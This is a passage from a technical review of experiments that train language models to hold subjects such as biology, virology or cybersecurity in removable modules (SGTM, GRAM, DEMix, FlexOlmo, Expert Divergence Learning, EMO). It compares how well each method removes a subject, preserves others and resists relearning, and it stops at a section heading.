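For their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block. From the model's dimensions, that comes to about 4.2 million of its 254 million parameters, or 1.7%. The training rules depend on the label:

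| Label | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole model | Reserved only |
| Retain | Reserved parameters set to zero | All others |
| None | Whole model | All |

The rule for retain text helps preservation because it trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved part. The unlabelled group in these experiments was mostly a random sample of harmless text, not documents that a classifier was unsure about. It included 75% of the English stories in one experiment and 90% of the non-biology articles in the other.

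### Removing Spanish when labels are missing

For a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate a collection of children's stories into Spanish. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions and treated Spanish as the subject to remove. As before, they hid some of the labels at random.

When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained with SGTM ended with almost the same loss on Spanish as a model trained on no Spanish. Its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained on data from which a filter had removed 99% of the Spanish. It was about as good as the filtered model's English 80% of the way through training.

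The researchers also measured how much the model had learned from the unlabelled Spanish in the parameters that remained. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the ablated SGTM model. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish:

leakage = equivalent tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled forget tokens

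With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. A filter with 98% recall would miss 200 million tokens about a hazardous subject in a trillion-token corpus. If the same leakage rates held for that subject, the missed tokens would have the same effect as 1 to 4 million tokens.

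Leakage between academic subjects would probably be worse. Spanish and English share few words, so they are easier to separate than virology and immunology. The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting parameters can leave a model assigning extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge is intact. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere in the paper by training one adjustment per vocabulary item after the deletion, but not when they measure leakage.

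The labels were also hidden at random, so the unlabelled Spanish resembled the labelled Spanish. Real classifiers tend to miss borderline documents, which may share fewer features with the labelled ones and so be harder to absorb. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) draws the same distinction between random errors and systematic blind spots. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in their tests with several modules. They also hypothesize that absorption explains their method's advantage over filtering.

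To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues gave a trained SGTM model new stories in English and Spanish, with all masking turned off. For each group of parameters, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved parameters, and English stories mainly updated the others. This supports the idea that the reserved parameters absorb updates from unlabelled text on their subject.

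The evidence is weaker that the other parameters learn little from such text, which is the claim that matters most for removal. Spanish text produced only slightly smaller updates to those parameters than English text did. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they did not measure direction. The low leakage is therefore better evidence of absorption than the gradients are.

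### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second SGTM experiment divided text by subject, using an imperfect classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and they labeled each article with only its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles were the forget set and made up 3.7% of the tokens.

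The study compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on related subjects. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with filtered data trained on more of the remaining articles.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into differences in training compute. They trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and fitted the curve loss = α × *C*^(−β), where *C* is training compute. From this curve they calculated the compute ratio, the share of the full unfiltered model's compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as the model being tested. The compute penalty is one minus this ratio, so a penalty of 38% means an unfiltered model could do as well with 62% of the compute. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything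 else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter. On general subjects such as culture, geography and history, its loss was a little higher than the unfiltered model's. Both filtered models had lower losses on these subjects because they had trained on more of that text. On the related subjects, SGTM's loss was between those of the two filtered models. Removing "Military and Warfare" instead of biology gave similar results.

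The penalties are only approximate. Dropping biology lets the weakly filtered model train on about 4% more of everything else, yet its gain on general subjects equals that from 10% more compute. A small difference in loss evidently corresponds to a large difference in compute, so SGTM's 5% penalty on general subjects could easily be off by a few percentage points.

Shilov and colleagues stress that SGTM had a higher biology loss than the filters at any given loss on other subjects. This compares the finished SGTM model with filtered models partway through training. A developer with a fixed budget would compare finished models and face a harder choice, because SGTM removes somewhat more biology than the weak filter but does far more damage to medicine and chemistry.

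The 99% also overstates the effect of ablation, because the model had never learned much biology. Its penalty on biology was already 85% before ablation. Training on labelled biology articles could update only 1.7% of the parameters, which was evidently too few to learn the subject well. This weakness hardly matters to a developer who wants to remove biology, but it defeats the purpose of a module that gives vetted users full access to it.

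The researchers therefore tried a looser version. It reserved 256 neurons per block and let biology articles update some shared parameters, namely the feed-forward networks' output weights and the embeddings that represent the vocabulary. The penalty on biology fell to 30% before ablation but was only 88% afterwards. The ablated model thus did better on biology than one trained without any biology articles, so the looser version failed the removal test.

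### Relearning after removal

If ablation only hides knowledge, a little further training should bring it back. Shilov and colleagues retrained every parameter of each model on equal parts biology and other text, and counted the steps until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology.

They also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the forget set. The RMU model recovered in 50 steps, the weakly filtered model in 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models in 350.

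The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of all the biology in the training corpus. Someone trying to restore the subject would therefore have to train the model on most of that biology again.

A generally weaker model might also take longer to relearn, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their loss on general subjects was about the same as SGTM's. SGTM still recovered about as slowly as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

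*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a more recent paper, also found a gap between knowledge a model never learned and knowledge suppressed afterwards. Its experiments, which included chess, compared models that had never been taught a skill with models that had lost it. Starting from the same competence, the untaught models needed about 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill, depending on how the other models had lost it. SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU is within that range.

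### Documents that belong to two subjects

Absorption addresses missing labels. An unlabeled story about trees is still about trees, and the method works if the model stores what it learns from the story with its other knowledge of trees. The paper on vaccine manufacture poses a different problem, because even a complete set of labels wouldn't settle where its method of protein purification belongs.

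Under SGTM, a paper with the forget label for virology can update only the reserved parameters. The shared parameters still take part in the forward pass, and they can already predict ordinary statistics, so the paper's statistical passages leave little error for the reserved parameters to learn from. But if its purification method appears mostly in virology papers, the shared parameters have had little chance to learn it, so the reserved parameters are more likely to learn it.

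If the paper is labeled retain instead, the reserved parameters are off and the rest of the model has to learn everything in the paper, including the virology, so absorption cannot occur. The Wikipedia experiment treated a random tenth of its articles on medicine and other non-biology subjects this way.

Absorption is most likely to work if the paper is left unlabelled. The reserved parameters can then learn the virology while the other parameters learn the engineering, without anyone marking the passages.

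In the Wikipedia experiment, the weakly filtered model and the SGTM model both trained on medical articles, many of which contain biology. The weakly filtered model ended with as much biology as an unfiltered model would learn with 5% of the compute, while the SGTM model ended with as much as one would learn with 1%. Some of the biology in the medical articles probably went into SGTM's reserved parameters and was removed when they were ablated, although damage from the ablation could also account for part of the difference.

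But SGTM's penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment was 31 points higher than the weak filter's. On general subjects it was 15 points higher, which is a rough estimate of the penalty the method adds on any subject. About half of the 31-point difference therefore seems specific to subjects close to biology. The reserved parameters may also have absorbed knowledge that biology shares with medicine, but the experiment can't confirm this because nobody labelled the shared passages.

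Absorption thus seems to help with removal when a document belongs to two subjects, but it makes preservation worse. It can capture biology that the labels missed, but removing a shared fact from biology also removes it from medicine. Its boundaries depend on what the model treats as similar, as they did with California and Massachusetts.

Finer labels would solve part of the problem. Rathi and Radford argue that models can learn an ability from short runs of tokens inside longer documents, so a developer could route only the virological passages of the vaccine paper. This works if the subjects occupy different passages. For a sentence that covers both subjects, the developer could use an intermediate weight, like the one for "bird", but then each part of the model would learn some of its content. Ablation would remove some of the engineering and leave some of the virology.

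### Small models and next-token loss

The models in these removal experiments had between 8 million and 700 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. Leakage fell as the models grew, but the experiments showed this only for Spanish, in models with 8 to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues have since trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* used up to 32 billion, but it added modules to an already trained model and left that model unchanged, so it doesn't test whether subjects separate as a model first learns them. Biology was also a much larger share of Wikipedia than a hazardous speciality would be of a real training corpus.

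All of the removal results rely on loss, because the SGTM models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Loss is an average over tokens, so a few very bad predictions could raise it even if most of the knowledge remained. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that SGTM had raised the loss moderately across many biology tokens. Even so, a model can get worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles and still keep the few facts someone would need to do harm. It may also use facts that a user supplies in the prompt, a weakness that Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share with data filtering.

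Larger models would allow better tests but might not separate the subjects more cleanly. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may overlap too much with general knowledge for filtering or modular training to isolate them.

These experiments also reserved parameters for only one subject at a time, whereas a taxonomy has many. Cloud and colleagues suspect that simply giving many concepts their own regions would lead to high training loss.

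## Training experiments that give each subject its own module

To follow a subject taxonomy, a model needs many modules that work both alone and together. Researchers have trained such models since 2021, at first to use fewer computing resources or to let the owners of private data withdraw it later.

### From DEMix to FlexOlmo

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) sorted training text by source into eight domains: medical papers, computer science papers, US court opinions, Reddit comments, product reviews, web pages and two collections of news. Each domain had its own expert in every feed-forward layer, but all domains shared the attention layers and the embeddings.

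The researchers measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better. Compared with an ordinary model trained for the same time, their largest model lowered perplexity on computer science papers from 13.5 to 12.2 but raised it on Reddit comments from 28.4 to 30.6. It also did worse on web pages and on one of the news collections. These three domains are broad and overlap with the others, so they probably gain most from shared parameters.

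Mixing the experts lowered perplexity on Reddit comments to 28.1. Gururangan and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each domain was given the text so far, and weighted the experts accordingly. The estimate for the Reddit comments was about 80% Reddit, 11% web pages and 8% news, and the researchers concluded that their datasets were not as "distinct or mutually exclusive as we assume".

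They also tested removal in their smallest model. Perplexity on medical papers was 12.4 with the medical expert and 18.6 without it, while a model that had never trained on medical papers scored 21.9. Deleting the expert therefore raised loss by about 70% as much as filtering out the papers did. On web pages, deletion raised perplexity to 27.3, above the filtered model's 25.4, which also fails the removal test. The researchers warn that deleting an expert can't guarantee complete forgetting, because every domain also trains the shared parameters.

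In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained an entire model for each domain and combined the models' predictions. Combinations of models trained on random portions of the data performed poorly, so dividing the data by domain helped.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) merged models trained on different subjects into one. They made three copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They used the feed-forward networks from these copies and the original as the four experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. They averaged the attention layers, then trained the whole model on all the data so that a router could learn to choose among the experts.

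Even before the merger, training on one subject affected ability in another. Training on mathematics raised the score on a programming test from 12.8 to 25.0, compared with 31.7 from training on code, perhaps partly because mathematical text contains code. Training on code lowered the score on school mathematics from 14.7 to 12.0. After the merger, the router sent many tokens in school mathematics problems to the code and general experts, and used the mathematics expert more for harder problems. Without load balancing, the model relied heavily on the mathematics expert for everything and hardly used the code expert.

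*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let data owners contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each owner freezes a model trained on public text and trains one new expert beside it, along with the row of numbers that the router needs to score that expert. To merge the contributions, a developer collects the experts and stacks the rows. Since nothing else in the model changes, deleting an expert and its row removes everything the model learned from that owner's documents.

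That guarantee covers documents but not abilities. On four programming tests, the public model scored 1.1, a model trained further on code scored 21.0, and one trained further on mathematics scored 15.8. So the combined model would probably keep much of its programming ability if the owner of the code withdrew it.

Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by deleting the news expert, which made the model worse at writing news articles and had little effect on unrelated tasks. But this was an easy test, because the news expert had little to add. The public model already scored 76.0 at writing news, although a classifier had removed news articles from its training text, and the full combination of eight experts scored only 80.7.

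A newer design suggests that such modules are also hard to make self-contained. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), an expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task when the shared vocabulary embeddings were frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training. It scored 46.4 when training could also update the embeddings, because the task used new special tokens. The merged model had five experts. Running four of them worked almost as well as running all five, but with fewer than four, performance on mathematics and code dropped substantially.

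### How GRAM trains its modules

In DEMix, text from every domain freely updates the shared parameters, while FlexOlmo freezes them. Roland and colleagues chose something in between for their method of July 2026, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each block of the model has a large core network, which is always on, and one small auxiliary module per sensitive subject. Their outputs are simply added:

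output = core(*x*) + Σ *m*ᵢ × moduleᵢ(*x*)

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no learned router. The label determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which are on afterwards.

| Text in the batch | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the core with probability *p* |
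| Core | Core, plus one random module with probability *q* | Everything that is on |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | Everything |

For these updates, the core includes the attention layers and the embeddings. Using the random module in the second row trains the core to work both with and without modules, but it also trains the virology module on some ordinary text.

Roland and colleagues also use compute ratios, but calculate them from the learning curve of one baseline design trained on all the data. For each subject, the researchers record the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve to it:

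*L*(*s*) = *A* × (*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

In this formula *s* is the number of training steps, and *A*, *s*₀ and α are fitted constants. Read backwards, the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss. The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = steps to reach the tested model's loss / steps to reach the baseline's final loss

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and ends with a loss of 3.0, with α = 0.1 and *s*₀ = 0. A model with a loss of 3.1 does as well as the baseline did after 10,000 × (3.0/3.1)¹⁰ ≈ 7,200 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.72. A loss of 3.3 gives a ratio of about 0.39. A model that ends with a lower loss than the baseline has a ratio above 1.

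### Removing topics from children's stories

The researchers first tried GRAM by training a 26-million-parameter model on two million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) and left the other 44 in the core.

For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the core topics alone and four on the core plus one extra topic each. They also trained LoRA adapters on top of a core-only model, and applied MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The last column of the table gives the ratio after brief retraining on the removed topics.

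| Method | Core topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM matched filtering closely in every column, with one training run instead of five. MaxEnt's removal disappeared almost completely after retraining.

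Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78, meaning that, on average, a model trained on no stories about a topic predicted them as well as the baseline did 78% of the way through its training. Most of what a model needs for a story about aliens, such as grammar, dialogue, and children who hear strange noises, is also in other stories. In one sample, a boy called Samuel wakes to a whirring sound outside. GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with shiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The filtered model also produced a robot, so GRAM without the module and the filtered model could both still tell a story, but not one about aliens.

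DEMix did badly, and Roland and colleagues blame its lack of a shared core, which forces every expert to learn basic language from its own stories. That would explain the poor results on the four small topics. It explains the 0.25 on the core topics less convincingly, because the expert for those topics had most of the data. All DEMix's experts are the same size, so the core expert may have been too small.

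The settings *p* and *q* make the conflict between removal and preservation measurable. The ratio for removed topics was 0.69 when auxiliary stories never updated the core (*p* = 0) and 0.89 when they always did (*p* = 1). In the second case, retraining raised it to 0.97. As *p* went from 0 to 1, the ratio for core topics rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04. Some of that gain may come from the core getting more updates, whatever their topic. The researchers found no value of *p* that improved removal without lowering performance elsewhere.

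With *q* = 0, the core ratio was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never processed core stories and interfered with them. With *q* between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. With *q* = 1, the core had always run with a module, and its ratio without one was only 0.79. The middle settings make the core stable but lower its best performance.

Roland and colleagues then increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20, keeping those topics' combined share of the training text at 20%. The core ratio stayed around 0.88 and the ratio for kept topics around 0.9. For removed topics, the ratio rose with the number of topics, from 0.65 to 0.74 before retraining and from 0.71 to 0.84 after it. The modules did not interfere with each other, but removal became somewhat less effective as each module had less training text.

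### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and about 16 billion tokens of core text, made up of educational web pages, program code and a sample of general scientific papers. The four auxiliary subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers were processed the same way as the specialist ones, so the model couldn't score well on virology just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

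GRAM and the LoRA adapters scored close to the filtered models on core text, kept subjects and removed subjects. To test whether the removal was superficial, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, roughly 1.3% of the training data on that subject. GRAM, LoRA and the filtered models recovered little, while MaxEnt closed most of its gap with the baseline. This test represents an attacker with few resources. With much more data, they expect even a filtered model to recover partly.

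A module can also be switched on partway. When the researchers multiplied the virology module's output by a number rising from 0 to 1, the virology ratio climbed steadily to about 0.98 and the core ratio stayed near 1. In a sentence about latency in a herpes virus, switching the module off raised the loss mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on ordinary ones. This is the pattern one would hope for, though the researchers chose that sentence as an illustration.

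With all four modules on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. This is encouraging evidence that the modules work independently, but the tests cover only six of the sixteen possible configurations: the core-only model, the four single modules and the full set.

Each document's label came from its source. "Cybersecurity" meant papers that the preprint archive arXiv lists under cryptography and security, networking, or operating systems, so a paper on scheduling tasks in an operating system would have trained the cybersecurity module. The educational web pages all counted as core, including any that explained how viruses replicate, and the filtered models were trained on them too. When GRAM matches filtering here, it has removed what the virology papers taught, but the model can still retain any virology from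 the web pages.

### Missing labels and larger models

In a separate test with 400 million parameters, the researchers hid a random half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as core, while GRAM trained on it with every module on. With all modules off, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA (lower means better removal). Absorption probably explains the difference, as in the earlier single-subject experiments. GRAM's core ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers reported only the model without its modules, so the test doesn't show how much virology a vetted user would regain by switching a module on. They also had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size to get good results.

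Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text with model size and keeping the auxiliary subjects at 1% of the core. GRAM's results tracked those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratios on removed subjects fell, both before and after retraining. They suggest that a small model spends most of its training on generic language, which it can learn from any text, while a large one learns more of what is specific to virology and so loses more when that subject is removed.

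This trend looks better than it is for two reasons. Every model was retrained on the same amount of text, which was a smaller fraction of the original training text for larger models. The ratios are also relative to a baseline that improves with model size. In a blog post on the work, Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they are supposed to lack. A 5-billion-parameter model with a ratio of 0.5 does as well on virology as a model of that size halfway through its training, which could be far better than a fully trained 50-million-parameter model does.

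The largest model also had an unexpectedly high ratio on virology with the virology module on. The researchers traced this to a change in how the software added up gradients from different batches. In a check on a 200-million-parameter model, that change alone raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged. They trained the two largest sizes only once, so the trend at those sizes is uncertain.

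### Four distant subjects and one shared core

GRAM is the best evidence so far that one model can hold several removable subjects. It is much weaker evidence that a taxonomy can divide everything a model knows, because 99% of the text, including law, cookery, chemistry and most of biology, went into a single core. Apart from its four modules, the model learned in the usual way. In the story experiment with 20 topics, 80% of the text still went into the core.

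The four subjects are also far apart. Virology and Lisp share little beyond English and some arithmetic. No experiment gave virology and immunology a module each, and those subjects overlap enough that one would expect their modules not to be independent.

The researchers also did not report what happened to the core subjects closest to virology, and an average over all core text could easily hide damage there. Suppose cell biology is 1% of the core and its loss rises by a severe 0.5 nats when the virology module is turned off. The average loss would rise by only 0.005 nats, which would lower the core ratio in the earlier example from 1 to about 0.98.

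The core also learns from the sensitive text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the training program sampled virology text at about three times its share of the data, and half of those samples updated the core, so the core was updated on virology about 1.5 times as often as in ordinary training. Removal still worked, which again points to absorption. This result doesn't show whether a module could absorb content that the core also needs for other subjects.

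Even these subjects may not have been fully separate. In the test with missing labels, a model filtered with complete labels had a core ratio of 0.92, compared with 0.99 for the model whose filter missed half of the sensitive text. Roland and colleagues think the text the filter missed probably helped with other subjects. But the filtered models in the 800-million-parameter experiment averaged 0.99 on core text, so the effect may not be general.

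The researchers list this problem first among their limitations. They write that "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method" when an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with wanted ones.

### Pushing 49 domains towards different experts

Alibaba's Expert Divergence Learning comes closer to a full taxonomy, because every training document has a label. Li and colleagues used 49 labels, most of them WebOrganizer's topics in English and Chinese. They kept the usual MoE design, in which the router can pick any expert, and added a penalty for routing different domains alike.

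For each batch, the training program averages the router's probabilities over all the text in each domain, which gives one distribution over the experts per domain. It then compares every pair of domains using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum if they have no expert in common. The penalty is the average of −log(divergence) over all pairs, so the pairs with the most similar distributions add the most to it.

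Li and colleagues motivate the penalty by splitting the variation in routing into two parts. Entropy, written *H*, measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If *H*(all) is the entropy of the average distribution for the whole batch, then

- total variation = *H*(all) − average *H* of single tokens,
- between domains = *H*(all) − average *H* of the domains' distributions,
- within domains = average *H* of the domains' distributions − average *H* of single tokens.

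The last two add up to the total. Take a batch that is half virology and half law, with two experts, A and B, and a router that sends each token to one of them with certainty. Single tokens then have an entropy of 0. If each expert receives half of all tokens, the total variation is 1 bit, but it can be divided in very different ways:

| Virology tokens sent to A | Law tokens sent to A | Between domains | Within domains |
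|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

All three cases satisfy load balancing equally, since each expert gets half of the tokens. In the first case, the experts might divide the work by grammar, with nouns going to expert A and verbs to expert B. The new penalty pushes the router towards the last case.

The researchers trained models with 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The largest model's average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose from 35.59 to 36.65. With only three labels (English, Chinese and mathematics), it reached 36.34. Half of the total gain came from a single test of difficult science questions, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, did not improve. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage at four points late in training, but all four were in the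 same run, so they don't show how much the result would vary between runs.

Treating each document as its own domain gave a slightly worse training loss than using 49 labels, which suggests that grouping documents by topic helps the model a little.

A developer can't tell from these results whether a subject could be removed. The penalty applies to the router's choices, so a law expert can still learn statistics that the virology expert also learns. All subjects share the attention layers, which have no penalty. Full separation was also impossible, because the 15-billion-parameter model has 96 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so at most twelve of the 49 domains could have eight experts to themselves.

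The evidence of separation also covers broader categories than the subject labels. Li and colleagues compared how the model used its experts on English, Chinese and mathematical text, and found that the penalty made the three patterns of use more distinct. This comparison doesn't show whether the patterns for health and science became more distinct within English.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the router's assignments one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. This generally hurt the models trained with the penalty more than the ordinary model, which means their experts were less interchangeable. But experts for punctuation, dates and verb endings would also be hard to interchange, and deleting any of them would hurt the model's performance on every subject.

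A better test is to remove the experts that the model uses most for one subject and measure the damage to its performance on every subject. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) set criteria for this before running its experiments on the open model Command A+. A group of 16 experts counts as a module only if removing it hurts performance on its own kind of text clearly more than removing 16 random experts does, and hurts performance on every other kind at most a third as much. The study tested the groups that the router favoured for mathematics, code, general text, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and most of the apparent modularity disappeared.

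## Training experiments that let groups emerge from the data

GRAM and Expert Divergence Learning both need a list of subjects before training starts. Other researchers let the model form its own groups, then look for the experts it uses for a given subject. The most developed example is *EMO*, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model released in May 2026 by Ryan Wang, Akshita Bhagia and Sewon Min of the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Berkeley.

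### One pool of experts per document

In an ordinary MoE, the router chooses experts for each token separately, so a single article can use nearly all of them. EMO's router first chooses a pool of experts for the whole document, then chooses each token's experts from that pool. This requires no document labels, only the assumption that the tokens in a document usually belong to the same domain.

For each token *t*, the router produces a set of probabilities *p*ₜ, one per expert. In a document of *T* tokens,

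pool = the *d* experts with the highest values of (1/*T*) Σ *p*ₜ

For each token, the router then sets the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and picks the top *k*. Suppose a layer has ten experts, a pool of four and two experts per token. If the paper on vaccine manufacture gets experts 2, 3, 6 and 9, a comma in it that would normally go to experts 1 and 3 goes to expert 3 and whichever of 2, 6 and 9 has the highest probability.

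Load balancing made this hard to train. Lasy and colleagues had suggested that balancing expert use over a small batch spreads each subject across many experts, and EMO's developers ran into a similar conflict. Balancing over a few documents pushed each document's tokens toward different experts, while the pool limited them to a shared subset, and training became unstable. The developers therefore balanced expert use over the documents on all their processors combined, so that use had to be even across many documents but not within each one.

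Pool size also mattered. In a trial with 130 billion training tokens, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts per layer but 33.6 with all 128. A model trained with a random pool size for each document scored 38.1 with all 128.

The final model has 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert that always runs. The researchers trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data.

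| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO roughly matches the standard model, as the researchers say, but it did worse on four of the five measures, and its mathematics score was about a seventh lower. Models trained on 130 billion tokens showed the same pattern, so the small losses are probably real.

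### Keeping a quarter of the experts

To test whether the groups worked on their own, the researchers ran a sample of questions from one subject through the model, ranked the experts by their average routing probability, and kept only the top ones in each layer. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for the standard model. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15.

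MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25. EMO scored 42.8 with all its experts and 41.4 with a quarter of them, so it kept 92% of its margin over guessing. A ten-point drop would leave the standard model with less than half its margin.

A single question with a few worked examples was enough to find the right experts. On school mathematics, EMO did as well with 16 experts per layer as with all 128. When the researchers kept only eight per layer and asked how much longer one boy had slept than another, EMO answered correctly, while the standard model repeated the number 2005.

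The averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which collects questions that fit nowhere else. Among models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch. The researchers excluded it because it is not a specific domain, and they take the failure as evidence that abilities are localized. The failure also means the good results apply to questions someone has already sorted by subject.

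The researchers also took the standard model after its trillion tokens of training and introduced document pools only in the final phase. This model scored 38.8 on MMLU with a quarter of its experts and 42.3 with all of them. About 5% more training had removed most of the ten-point penalty while barely hurting the full model's performance. This supports the idea that the mixed experts in ordinary models are one of several arrangements that work about equally well.

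### The groups that formed

To see what the groups were, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by how the router treated them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, described the clusters. The standard model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. EMO's included health and wellness, US politics and elections, news reporting, and reviews of films, music and books.

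Some of this contrast follows from the method. A "the" in a medical article has to use that article's pool, so EMO could hardly have sent every "the" to the same experts. Different articles about health also came to use similar pools, which is more informative because the training rule doesn't require it.

Some of EMO's clusters are not subjects. News reports and reviews are forms of writing, and other clusters contain spam, gambling or adult content. One cluster consists of the first token of each document, which the model has to process without any context. A library would treat subject and form as separate facets, but EMO's clusters mix them.

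The researchers also compared EMO's routing with WebOrganizer's 24 topics, using 20 million documents. They averaged the router's probabilities for each topic and calculated the cosine similarity between topics, which is 0 if two topics share no experts and 1 if they use all experts in the same proportions. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model, while scores in EMO were generally below 0.4, especially in later layers. Related topics had more similar routing than unrelated ones.

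Two topics with a similarity of 0.4 can still share many experts. If each topic used 32 experts equally, their cosine similarity would be the number of shared experts divided by 32, so 0.4 would mean about 13 in common. Two random sets of 32 would share about eight. EMO's groups therefore place topics close together much as a human subject taxonomy does, but the groups overlap.

### Clusters assigned to blocks of parameters

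*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), from the German security research centre CISPA, combines automatic grouping with gradient routing. A program first clusters the training data by meaning. The researchers then divide the model's parameters into blocks and train a small router to decide which block gets the main update from each cluster. As in the original gradient routing, only the backward pass changes.

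To remove a training example, the developer freezes the router and applies an existing unlearning method to the block that holds the example's information. The researchers tested this on the unlearning benchmarks TOFU, which uses facts about invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news and books. Compared with existing methods, this preserved more of the models' other abilities, with about the same forgetting and remaining privacy risk.

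The gain was therefore in preservation rather than removal. The experiment also targeted particular training examples, which is easier than targeting a subject, because a developer can look up which cluster an example belongs to, while a subject such as virology may be spread over several clusters and blocks. Clustering also doesn't settle borderline cases such as the vaccine paper.

### Sorting small experts after training

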